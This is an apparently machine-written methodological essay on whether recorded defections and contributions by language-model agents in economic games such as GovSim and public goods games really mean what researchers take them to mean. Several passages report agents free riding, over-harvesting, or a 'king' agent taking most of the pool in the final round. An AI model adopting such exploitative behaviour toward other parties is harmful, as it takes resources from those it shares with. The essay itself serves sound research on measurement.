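# Checking that recorded defections and contributions mean what they are taken to mean in cooperation experiments with language-model agents

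## What a recorded defection or contribution is meant to show

Researchers study whether AI systems can work together by placing language-model agents in simplified economic games. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action, such as how many tokens to pay into a fund or how many fish to take from a lake. The games and most of the vocabulary come from economics and psychology, where experimenters have run such games with people for decades. Researchers say that an agent "contributes" or "cooperates" when it pays in, and "defects" when it holds back or takes more than its share. They count these actions to draw conclusions about which models are selfish and which rules, messages or penalties make a group of agents behave better.

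Suppose five agents fish one lake, with a quota of 10 fish each per round, and the log shows one agent taking 25. The experimenter's software records this as a defection. The agent may have gained at the expense of the other four. It may have taken fish that the others had left and that the lake would have replaced before the next round, so nobody lost anything. Or it may have misread its instructions and mistaken the quota for a minimum. The log shows 25 in every case, so telling them apart requires knowing how the lake regrows, what the other agents caught and what the agent had read.

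### Payoffs that make a dilemma

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by an action that leaves the group worse off if all take it. With two players and two actions, each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) lists the usual inequalities. Mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection (R > P) or cooperating alone (R > S). Two cooperators together get more than a cooperator and a defector together (2R > T + S). The players also have some reason to defect, which means that at least one of T > R and P > S holds. The payoffs R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0 satisfy all of these conditions.

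The "or" in the last condition matters for measurement. If both T > R and P > S hold, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and defection is a dominant move, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If only T > R holds, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classes the game as Chicken, and if only P > S holds, as a Stag Hunt, where a player who defects on a cooperator gains nothing by it and usually loses. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, a review of the psychological research, counted a game as a social dilemma only if defection gives each individual a higher payoff "no matter what the other individuals in society do". Van Lange (2013) places this among a range of definitions in use. So an experimenter can correctly call a game a social dilemma and still record, as defections, actions that earned the defector less than cooperating would have. To find out whether this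 happened, the experimenter has to check the payoffs in the situation that the agent actually faced.

For larger groups, two curves replace the four letters: C(x) is a cooperator's payoff and D(x) a defector's payoff when x of the other agents cooperate. A plot of both curves against x is called a Schelling diagram. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses them to extend the conditions to N players. An agent must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, C(N − 1) > D(0), and better than a lone cooperator does, C(N − 1) > C(0). D(x) must also exceed C(x) when few others cooperate, or when many do, or both.

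The own gain from a defection is the actor's payoff from defecting minus its payoff from cooperating, with the other agents' actions held fixed. On the curves it is D(x) − C(x), read at the x that held when the agent acted. The harm to others is what the other agents lose, now or later, because the actor defected instead of cooperating. If all agents face the same payoffs, each of the x cooperators drops from C(x) to C(x − 1), and each of the N − 1 − x defectors drops from D(x + 1) to D(x), which gives

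harm = x[C(x) − C(x − 1)] + (N − 1 − x)[D(x + 1) − D(x)].

An example from Dawes shows both the herdsman's own gain and the harm to others. A pasture feeds ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each. Suppose each bull belongs to a different herdsman. If one herdsman adds an eleventh bull, every bull reaches only 900 pounds. That herdsman now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800 pounds. The other nine lose 100 pounds each, a total harm of 900 pounds.

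### The two standard games

In the public goods game each of N agents receives an endowment e and chooses a contribution c. The experimenter adds up all contributions to a total G, multiplies it by a factor α that is larger than 1 and smaller than N, and divides the result equally:

payoff = (e − c) + αG/N.

A contributor thus gets back α/N of each unit it puts in, a fraction called the marginal per capita return (MPCR). Since the MPCR is below one, the contributor loses 1 − α/N on each unit, while the others together receive (N − 1)α/N.

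Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with seven agents, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, the MPCR is about 0.23, so an agent that keeps its 20 tokens gains 15.4 and the other six together lose 27.4. But each round the agents chose between two pools, one with penalties and rewards and one without, and only a pool's members shared its proceeds, so the MPCR depended on how many agents joined. In a pool of two it is 0.8, and an agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains only 4. In both situations, the researchers label any agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer a "free rider".

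In the common-pool game, the agents take from a stock that regrows. The lake in the opening example holds at most 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. The sustainable threshold is the largest total harvest that does not lower the next round's stock. For a full lake it is 50, since the remaining 50 fish double to 100, so each of the five agents has a quota of 10. If one agent catches 25, as in the opening example, and the other four take 10 each, the total is 65 and the remaining 35 fish double to only 70. If the other four take 5 each, the total is 45 and the remaining 55 fish are enough to refill the lake. The agent exceeds its quota by 15 fish in both cases, but in the second it stays within the slack, the part of the threshold that the others left untaken.

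Own gain is harder to define here than in a one-round game. In the current round alone, the agent that reduced the lake to 70 gains 15 fish. But a stock of 70 sustains a harvest of only 35, or 7 fish for each agent. If all five agents settle at that level, the overfisher gets 3 fewer fish a round than before, and its advantage is gone after five rounds. Overfishing therefore leaves it better off if three rounds remain but worse off if ten do, and in either case the other four agents together lose 12 fish a round. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon, so an experimenter who reports an own gain has to say how many rounds it covers. The fixed quota can also err in the opposite direction. If five agents each take their permitted 10 fish at a stock of 70, they exceed the threshold by 15, but the log contains no defection.

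Some common-pool games have no threshold that can be stated as a single number. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called OpenHarvest, in which an eaten apple grows back faster when more apples hang near it. The rate also depends on hidden rules about colour and ripeness, so the harm to the group from eating an extra apple depends on which apple it is.

### From the count to the concept

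A program can read the number of fish an agent took from a log, but researchers have to infer defection from that number. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the terms social scientists use for this kind of inference to computer science. A construct is an abstraction of theoretical interest, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, that researchers cannot observe and so infer from things they can. The rule they use to infer it is its operationalisation. For example, "took more than 10 fish" operationalises defection. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and that researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence.

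One of their cases closely resembles the fishing quota. Some American health-care providers use models to pick the patients who need extra care, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had incurred much lower costs than white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients picked by one such model were Black. A catch above quota likewise depends both on the agent's readiness to take from others and on how much the others happened to leave. An operationalisation should use all the observable facts that bear on the construct and no others, a requirement Jacobs and Wallach discuss as substantive validity. The quota count leaves out the stock, the regrowth and everyone else's catch.

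Two research groups can also define the same word in very different ways. Hughes and colleagues plotted payoff curves for their games by restricting what some agents could do. In a harvesting game, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, they made free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues left every action available and assigned roles through prompts, which told a "cooperator" that it cared about the whole group and a "defector" that it cared only about its own score. Such a defector can still clean. Either method can be used to measure each role's payoff, but the first defines defection by what an agent is able to do and the second by the goal its prompt gives it. A researcher who watches an agent without an assigned role still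 needs a rule for judging its individual acts.

Running more games does not fix a poor rule. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges of text, distinguishes random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, from systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction. Repetition averages out random error but leaves systematic error in place. If the quota rule counts harmless catches as defections, it will do so in every run. Checking the count against a second measure built on the same quota helps little, because the two will agree by sharing the same error.

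In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 articles from leading social science journals. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept they were measuring but did not define it, and for 8 tasks they reported no validation. The models in those articles annotated texts or stood in for survey respondents rather than playing games, so the figures are at most a hint about cooperation experiments.

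### What each label requires

The forum post *What counts as defection?* starts from an informal definition that most researchers would accept: a player defects when it raises its own payoff at the expense of the group. The formal version compares an action with what the player would otherwise have done while everyone else acted the same. To count as a defection, the action must raise the player's payoff relative to that baseline and lower the weighted sum of all payoffs. An action that helps someone and hurts nobody, such as the harmless catch of 25 fish, is therefore never a defection.

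The post's definition of defection requires the sum of payoffs to fall, which is stricter than requiring some harm to others. If an agent gains 15 fish and the others lose 5, the group's total rises, so with equal weights the definition would not count this as defection, even though the others have a complaint. Adding up payoffs also assumes that a fish is worth the same to everybody. Dawes avoided such comparisons by defining the dilemma in terms of how each individual's own payoff differs between choices. The weaker condition, some harm to others, is better for checking a label, because an action that does not harm others is not defection under either condition. In the public goods game and in Dawes's pasture, the two conditions give the same result because the harm exceeds the gain.

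Both versions depend on the baseline, which the experimenter chooses and the post calls a free parameter. In the lake, the baseline is the quota, and 10 fish is a sensible quota only because five quotas of 10 add up to the threshold for a full lake.

When researchers report that a model defected, readers take it that the action benefited the agent and harmed others. They also take it that the agent understood what its options would do and turned down a cooperative one that it could have chosen. Understanding matters because it affects which motives can play a part in the choice. Dawes concluded from experiments on people that they must think about a dilemma and come to understand it before moral and altruistic concerns can influence what they do. An agent that has not grasped the payoffs may take too much without having weighed anyone's interests, including its own.

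A contribution counts as cooperation only if it benefits others and leaves the actor with a lower payoff than withholding would. The agent must also understand the rules and have an alternative, since an agent that contributes because it misread the rules, or because the program accepts no other reply, has not chosen to help. Experimenters can easily take the sacrifice for granted, because the word "contribute" suggests one. In OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, an agent in the cooperator role among four in the defector role earned more than a defector did when all five were defectors, because without any cleaning there are no apples. Cleaning in that position therefore benefits the cleaner as well as the others. Penalties for low contributions can similarly make contributing the move with the highest payoff in a public goods game.

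### Effects and motives

"The agent's catch lowered the stock by 30 fish" is a claim about an effect, while "The agent exploited the others" is a claim about a motive. "Motive" here need only mean the consideration that the choice depended on, so the second claim implies that the agent would have acted differently if there had been nothing to gain.

The established terms refer to both payoff differences and motives. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) follows common usage in calling T − R "greed" and P − S "fear", and describes agents as defecting out of one or the other. But the payoff table fixes T − R before any agent moves, and the value stays the same even if the agent picks its action at random. Dawes distinguished payoffs, which the situation fixes, from utilities, which are whatever in fact guides the choice. By definition, someone who passes up a larger payoff must have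 been following some other utility, and finding out which takes further research.

A claim about effects only needs to establish the agent's actual gain and the actual harm, whatever the agent understood. A claim about motive needs all the conditions, and the first two then refer to the gain and harm the agent could foresee. If all five agents choose their catch at the same moment, one that takes 25 cannot know that the others will take little enough to offset it. Its action may turn out to be harmless even though it risked the other agents' fish. An agent can also cause harm in good faith, by taking 10 from a lake that can no longer sustain that catch. Even when all the conditions are met, the motive remains an inference until someone varies the gain and checks whether the choice changes with it.

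An agent may clear no waste because its attempts fail or because it has decided to leave the cleaning to others, and a count of cleared waste doesn't distinguish the two. Guo and colleagues print a sample prompt from an OpenCleanup run in which an agent run by OpenAI's model GPT-6-Sol had cleared nothing in the first two trials or the first 120 steps of the third. In the first trial, the zero came at least partly from failed attempts. Agents in this game must discover by experiment which pairs of tools work, and this one fired its cleaning tools eight times without clearing anything. It fired only twice in the second trial, and by the end of that trial its notes on the other agents included the line "Let them clean while I harvest." The later zeros reflected this plan, though the agent also noted that it should check the river if apples stopped growing. The count also leaves out partial cleaning.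 Dark waste has to pass through two lighter stages before anyone can clear it, and the agent had found a pair of tools that performs the first step.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make both kinds of claim. By their count, agents run by OpenAI's o1-mini were free riders in 69% of cases, and agents run by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in none. These figures support a claim about tokens withheld, and if the size of the pool is known, the payoff formula gives how much the other members lose. The researchers also attribute successful cooperation to an inherent cooperative tendency, reasoning that their prompts set no cooperative goal. They cite the agents' written justifications, which are some evidence for this, about as strong as the notes in OpenCleanup. But Llama's agents chose the pool with penalties more than 99% of the time, and an agent that contributes to that pool may be cooperative or may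 be avoiding the penalties.

### How a wrong label distorts a comparison

Most of these experiments compare a control arm, in which agents play a game without the mechanism under test, with a treatment arm, in which they play the same game with the mechanism added. The mechanism might be a sanction, a message or a reputation system. If agents defect less often in the treatment arm, researchers credit the mechanism.

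Let d be the share of actions that really are defections and f the share that the rule wrongly counts as defections, and assume that the rule misses no real ones. The recorded defection rate in each arm is then d + f, and the recorded effect of the treatment is the change in d plus the change in f. If f is the same in both arms, it cancels out of the difference but still distorts the proportional change. For example, if f is 10% and the recorded rate halves from 40% to 20%, true defection has fallen by two thirds, from 30% to 10%.

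It is worse if f differs between the arms. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same problem with height. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so comparing the sexes on these reports gives too large a gap, however many profiles are collected. In a fishing game the treatment itself can change f, as in these two invented experiments with 100 catches in each arm.

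| Condition | Over quota, others lose | Over quota, nobody loses | Recorded defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, control arm | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Experiment 1, agents read a reminder of the quota | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Experiment 2, control arm | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Experiment 2, agents talk before fishing | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In the first experiment, the reminder stops agents from taking fish that nobody else wanted but doesn't change the harmful catches. Recorded defection falls by three quarters only because the harmless catches had been labeled as defections. In the second, talking leads most agents to hold back, so the lake stays full and a few agents then take part of the surplus. Harmful catches fall by two thirds, but recorded defection doesn't change. The second pattern is more awkward for researchers, because a treatment that produces restraint also produces the surplus that a quota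 rule miscounts as defection when agents take it.

All this assumes that the experimenter decides which agents get the treatment. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the agents chose each round between a pool with penalties and one without. A gap in contributions between the two pools could come from the penalties or from differences between the agents that chose each pool. Even labeling every contribution perfectly would not settle which.

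## Taking from a common pool when nothing is lost to others

A quota rule counts every fish an agent catches above 10 as taken from another agent. In the five-agent lake, this is true only if the other agents use their full quotas, and language-model agents often catch less than theirs.

### Slack and the harvest beyond it

Write S for the stock at the start of a round and H for the total harvest. The next stock is min(100, 2(S − H)), which is at least S as long as H is no more than S/2, so the sustainable threshold is always half the stock. If four agents take 5 fish each from a full lake, the fifth has a slack of 50 − 20 = 30:

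slack = sustainable threshold − harvest of the others (or zero, if they exceed it)

harvest beyond slack = own catch − slack (or zero, if the slack covers the catch)

If the fifth agent takes 25 fish, it exceeds its quota by 15 but stays within the slack, and the lake refills. Exceeding a quota in this way can be called slack harvesting, which is a descriptive name, not an established term. If the agent takes 35 instead, it exceeds the slack by 5, and the remaining 45 fish grow back only to 90. It has then exceeded its quota by 25, five times the amount that lowered the stock.

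How much the others lose from those 5 fish depends on the following rounds. If the four go on taking 5 each and the fifth agent takes 20 in the next round, 50 fish remain and the lake refills. The overfisher has then made up for its extra fish by catching less itself. But if all five agents take 10 fish each, as a fixed quota permits, the stock goes from 90 to 80, then to 60, then to 20, and they empty the lake in the next round.

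### What GovSim counts as over-usage

This lake comes from GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used it to test the models of the time. Five agents run by the same model fish for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same moment, then learn what everyone caught and talk it over. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The researchers define over-usage as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold:

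over-usage = (number of catches with r > f) / (number of agents × months survived)

Here r is one agent's catch and f is the sustainable threshold for all five agents together, so in a full lake the formula counts only individual catches above 50 tons. A catch that large lowers the stock even if nobody else fishes, so the formula never counts a catch that leaves the others no worse off. However, it can miss overfishing by the group. If five agents take 20 tons each, they empty the lake in the first month, but the formula gives an over-usage of zero.

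But the published results don't fit the published formula. In the fishery runs with Meta's Llama-2-70B, every agent caught exactly 20 tons before the lake collapsed in the first month, yet the reported over-usage is 59.72%. With five agents and one month, the formula can only give a multiple of 20% in each run, so the average over five runs must be a multiple of 4%. The researchers seem to have calculated over-usage by some other rule. This weakens their finding that agents overuse the resource by 22% when they cannot communicate. It doesn't affect their survival figures, which depend only on the stock.

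In GovSim's fishery, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o caught well below what the lake could sustain. All five runs lasted the full 12 months, and each agent caught about 71 tons of a possible 120. The group took about 30 tons a month when it could have taken 50. In an average month, the other four agents together took about 24 tons, so one agent could have taken 25 from a full lake and the lake would still have refilled.

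Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues later adopted the over-usage metric, along with GovSim's other measures, in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reprints the formula and gives over-usage a quarter of the weight in an overall score.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) describe over-usage in words, as the percentage of extraction actions above the sustainability threshold, which could mean the group's threshold or one agent's share of it. They ran GovSim with four agents, one of which had a plan for uncooperative behaviour, and over-usage ranged from 17% to 80% depending on the model. One agent in four accounts for at most 25% of the actions, so if these figures are shares of actions, the higher ones must include catches by agents without the plan. In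 the cooperative runs with two GPT models, over-usage was zero and each agent caught 10 tons a round. If the lake kept its original size, the four agents together caught 10 tons less than the sustainable limit each round, so any one of them could have doubled its catch without lowering the stock.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) drops the single-agent measure, which never exceeded 1.08% of harvests in the study's runs, too little to tell one experimental arm from another. It uses Overshoot instead, the share of completed rounds in which the total harvest exceeds half the stock. Because the remaining stock doubles after each harvest, these are exactly the rounds that leave the stock lower than before. An agent that takes a large share while the total stays within half the stock does not trigger Overshoot, but the measure does not show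 how large an excess was or which agent was responsible.

### A boss that takes what the workers leave

To identify which agents were responsible, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) compares each agent's catch with an equal share of the threshold. This measure, "per-capita over-usage", is the same as the quota rule.

Four agents share a pool of $120, which doubles after each of 12 rounds up to that maximum and collapses if less than $12 remains. A full pool refills completely if at least $60 is left, so each agent can take $15 without shrinking it. In the symmetric game, all four agents choose at once and may take up to $30 each. In the boss game, three workers choose first, without seeing one another's choices. The boss then sees what they took and may take up to $30. The king game has the same order of moves, but the king may take everything that remains. In a fourth game, the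 king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. On average, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than in the symmetric game, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The results of the first three games for the six models in the main analysis are below.

| Model | Symmetric: survival | Boss: survival | Boss's over-usage | King: survival | King's over-usage |
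|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 8.3% | 100% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 25.2% | 40% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 84.3% | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 50.3% | 0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5's boss took more than its share in every round of every run, and the pool survived every time. Borah does not divide over-usage into slack and depletion, but the published averages allow an estimate. The boss took about $30 a round and each of the three workers about $9, for a total of $57, which is below the sustainable limit of $60. The payoffs are consistent with this estimate. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has taken, so such a round pays the group $82. Eleven of these rounds and a final one in which the agents take everything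 pay $942, the average Borah reports. The boss's over-usage in the first eleven rounds was therefore slack harvesting. Because the boss moved last, it also knew how much slack there was.

A few dollars can greatly change the recorded over-usage of GPT-4o's king. Its average over-usage was 63.3%, with a confidence interval of ±44 points. Both numbers would result if the king took more than $15 in every round of three runs and in only one round of the other two. The pool survived in all five runs. In the run that Borah quotes, the peasants took $12 each, which left a slack of $24. If the king there took $18 each round instead of $15, its over-usage would rise from 0% to 100%, but neither amount would lower the next round's pool.

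A collapse means the total exceeded the threshold in at least one round, so slack cannot be the whole explanation. It does not show which agent was responsible or whether the earlier over-usage did any damage. Responsibility is clearest in the king games with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma-3-27B, where the peasants never exceeded their share and every run ended in the first round. One GPT-4o-mini king reasoned that $78 remained and took $72. If the pool was full at the start of that round, the peasants had taken $42, leaving $18 of slack, and the king took $54 more than that. With o4-mini, the peasants exceeded their share in every round too, so they and the king are both responsible for the collapse.

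In this game, taking from the pool costs the other agents money even when the pool refills completely, because the agents divide the value of whatever remains. In GovSim, by contrast, a fish left in the lake earns nobody anything. Each dollar an agent takes here brings it a third of a dollar and costs every agent, itself included, a quarter of a dollar. If the boss takes $30 instead of $15, it gains $1.25 and the three workers together lose $11.25, although the pool still refills completely. That fits the definition of defection, but so does a worker taking $9 instead of nothing. The group would earn most, $1,440 over the 12 rounds, if nobody took anything. Agents taking equal amounts start to deplete the pool when each takes more than $15, but each dollar taken does the same immediate harm below that line as above it.

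The workers may have taken only $9 each because they expected the boss to take the slack they left. They knew from their instructions that the boss would move last and could take $30. If it took the full $30, the three workers could take only $30 in total without lowering the pool. Because catches had to be multiples of $3, the most they could take in equal shares was $9 each. In the symmetric game, GPT-5's payoffs imply that its agents took about $15 each. The calculation of slack cannot detect whether the workers were leaving room for the boss, because it holds the other agents' catches fixed. An experimenter could test this by telling the workers that the boss may take at most $15 and checking whether they take more.

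### Blind choices, shared excess and the last round

GovSim's agents commit to a catch before they see anyone else's. Suppose one agent thinks the other four are equally likely to take 5 each or 10 each. If it takes 25 from a full lake, the next stock will be 100 in the first case and 70 in the second, while a catch of 10 would let the lake refill in both. Taking 25 therefore has an expected loss of 15 fish. If the others take 5 each, the catch does no harm, but it was still reckless given what the agent expected, so an experimenter who wants to judge the choice needs to use the expected loss. To calculate it, the experimenter can replace the others' actual catches with what the agent had reason to expect, such as last month's catches or a limit the group had agreed on.

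Something like this happened in Borah's king game with Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash. The peasants took more than their share in every round, before the king had moved, and the pool still survived all 12 rounds in every run. It survived because the king stayed within its own share in all but one round, a restraint the peasants relied on but could not enforce.

When several agents exceed the quota, the experimenter has to divide the harm among them. Suppose three agents take 5 fish each, a fourth takes 20 and a fifth takes 30, for a total of 65, and the lake grows back to 70. It would have grown back to 90 if the fourth agent had kept to the quota of 10, and to 100 if the fifth had. Attributing to each agent the difference it made gives 20 and 30, which adds up to 50, although the loss was only 30. This method can also attribute too little harm. If five agents ask for 25 each, they empty the lake,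 but the method attributes no harm to any of them, because the other four would have taken all 100 fish even if one had asked for only 10.

The Shapley value, a standard rule from cooperative game theory, makes the charges add up to the total loss. In the first example, the experimenter starts with both high takers at 10 fish, switches them one at a time to their actual catches, and notes how far the next stock falls at each step. Over the two possible orders, the average charge is 10 for the agent that took 20 and 20 for the agent that took 30. The rule is one of several defensible conventions for dividing blame, and it avoids both errors.

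The last round needs separate treatment because no later harvest depends on the stock. In GovSim's final month, an agent that takes fish the others don't want does them no harm, however far it exceeds the threshold. But if the agents together request more fish than the lake holds, GovSim allocates the fish at random, and an agent that makes a large request can take fish directly from another.

In Borah's game, taking more in the last round harms the other players. GPT-4o's king, which had held back until then, took about $75 in round 12, reasoning that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". With the peasants at $12 each, taking $75 instead of $15 earned the king $5 more and cost the peasants $45 in total. The last round also skews the comparison between games. In the symmetric game with Llama-3.3-70B, over-usage was 8.3%, or one round in twelve, and the total payoff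 of $920 matches four agents taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last. All of that baseline's over-usage therefore comes from the final round, which most of the king games never reached.

Slack harvesting can be unequal without being harmful. If one fisher takes 25 and four take 5 each, the four may object that the surplus should have been shared, even though the lake refills. Piatti and colleagues and Borah both report equality separately, using an index based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly a total is distributed. It is important to separate inequality from harm because an unequal catch can cause harm later through the other agents' reactions. In GovSim's discussions, catches well above the limit noticeably concerned the other agents. If they respond by abandoning their own restraint, the harm will appear in their later catches, which a calculation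 for the current round does not include.

### Restraint that helps nobody

The opposite mistake is to record every small catch as cooperation. In GovSim's fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run, and their over-usage was similar, at 0.35% and 0.51%. But GPT-4-turbo's agents caught about 109 tons each, and GPT-4o's only 71. The fish that GPT-4o's agents left did not go to other agents, and they did not add to later months' stock, because leaving more than 50 tons in the lake does not increase the next month's stock.

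In the fishing simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an agent can die from taking too little. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, uses up a fixed amount every round whatever it catches, and starves if its accumulated wealth falls below zero. The stock grows fastest at half the lake's capacity and barely grows when the lake is nearly full. With a capacity of 100 and the growth rate of the study's rich environment, a stock of 50 produces 15 new fish a round, while a stock of 90 produces only 5.4. A group that keeps its lake nearly full gives up fish that it could have taken indefinitely.

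The researchers started some agents with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones, such as maximising the catch while fish are abundant. In the rich environment, groups run by smaller models often lasted longer when they started with selfish norms, and altruistic groups sometimes took too little and starved. Agents that followed fixed rules instead of a language model showed the same pattern. For the language models, the mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival time, compared with 28% for the choice of model. In the harsh environment, where the stock regrows slowly, the larger models did better when they started with altruistic norms.

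These results also matter for the measure of survival time. Gupta and colleagues end the count when the stock runs out or the first agent starves, whichever comes first. A short run can therefore mean that the agents took too much or that at least one took too little, and a researcher who reads it as a failure of cooperation may be mistaking the second for the first. Recording how each run ended would distinguish the two cases.

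### Measuring the catch against the stock

Two calculations can replace the excess over quota. One is the harvest beyond slack. The other compares the next round's stock with what it would have been if the agent had taken its quota and everyone else's harvest had been unchanged. The table applies both to the five-agent lake. In the last row, the stock has already fallen to 70, so the quota is 7.

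| Stock | Others' total | Agent's catch | Excess over quota | Harvest beyond slack | Next stock | Next stock if the agent had kept to its quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 70 | 86 |

In the first three rows the calculations agree, and the stock falls by two fish for each fish beyond the slack. They differ in the fourth row, where the other agents have overfished. An agent that keeps to its quota there still goes 10 fish beyond a slack of zero, but the stock comparison correctly assigns it no extra harm. In the last row the agent stays within the slack, so the stock doesn't fall, but its catch prevents a recovery to 86. Harvest beyond slack is therefore reliable only for a full lake whose other users have stayed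 within the threshold. Its advantage is that anyone can calculate it from a published log. An experimenter can also deliberately create slack for every agent, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does with an abundance control.

The stock comparison also works where no single threshold exists, as in the apple-picking game of Guo and colleagues. The experimenter saves the state of the game, replaces one action and runs the environment forward. To measure the harm, the experimenter then has to work out how much of the difference in stock the other agents would have harvested in the remaining rounds. In a game like Borah's, the calculation must also include what the others lose in the same round, because each dollar taken costs them a total of 75 cents even when the pool refills.

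## Contributions that are the best move for the contributor

An agent that contributes to a public good helps the other members, but contributing may also be the action that earns it the most. In that case, its contribution doesn't show that it would give anything up for them. Contributing can earn the agent more than withholding because the return on each token is high, because other players or the experimenter penalise withholding, or because a partner can retaliate in later rounds.

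### How contributing comes to pay

In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is 1.6/4 = 0.4, so a player loses 0.6 on each token it contributes. With a multiplier of 5, the MPCR is 1.25, so each token earns the contributor a net 0.25 whatever the others do. Contributing is then a dominant move, and the game is no longer a social dilemma because nobody gains by withholding.

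A fine can also make contributing the best move when the MPCR is low. If the multiplier is 1.6 and the experimenter fines players 0.7 for each token they keep, a kept token is worth only 0.3 to the player, less than the 0.4 they get back from a contributed one.

| Rules for four players | Value of a kept token | Return to the contributor | Return to the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
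| Multiplier 5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Multiplier 1.6, fine of 0.7 per kept token | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Contributing pays more than withholding whenever the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) plus the fine that players expect for each withheld token exceeds 1. If the fine is 0.7 but the experimenter collects it in only half of the rounds, a kept token is worth 0.65 on average, and withholding pays more again if the MPCR is below 0.65. If contributions rise after an experimenter adds a fine, this shows that the agents respond to the fine, which may be all that the designer of a rule wants to know. It is not evidence that the agents care about one another.

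Repetition changes the incentive through what a partner will do later. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects in every later round. After each round the game continues with probability δ. A player that always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

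and a player that defects from the start can expect

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating pays more if R > (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ > (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a continuation probability of 0.7, cooperating earns 10 points on average and defecting earns 7.3, but at 0.4, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 5.7. A player that cooperates at 0.7 may therefore just be trying to earn more points for itself.

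The same formula works for the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, if the other three players contribute everything until someone withholds and nothing afterwards. If each player has 20 tokens per round, a player gets 32 while everyone contributes, 44 in the round when it alone withholds, and 20 in each round after that. The threshold is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), again 0.5.

These thresholds depend on the partner's strategy. Cooperating with a partner that always defects loses a point in every round. If the players know which round is the last, the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate until that round and then defect. An experimenter needs the continuation probability and the partner's strategy, as well as the payoff table, to tell whether cooperation in a repeated game lowered the agent's total payoff.

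### People in games where contributing pays

Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, found that people held back some of their money even when contributing all of it would have maximised their own payoff. They ran one game with an MPCR above 1, where full contribution was best for the player, and one with an MPCR below 1, where contributing nothing was best. The shortfall from full contribution in the first game was at least as large as the amount contributed in the second. Kindness would not produce this shortfall, because at an MPCR above 1 kindness and self-interest both favour contributing everything. Saijo and Nakamura interpreted it as spite, meaning that these people cared more about their rank in the group than about how much they earned. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007) repeated the design in China and found significant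 differences from the Japanese results, so the size of the shortfall in one population is a poor guide to its size in another.

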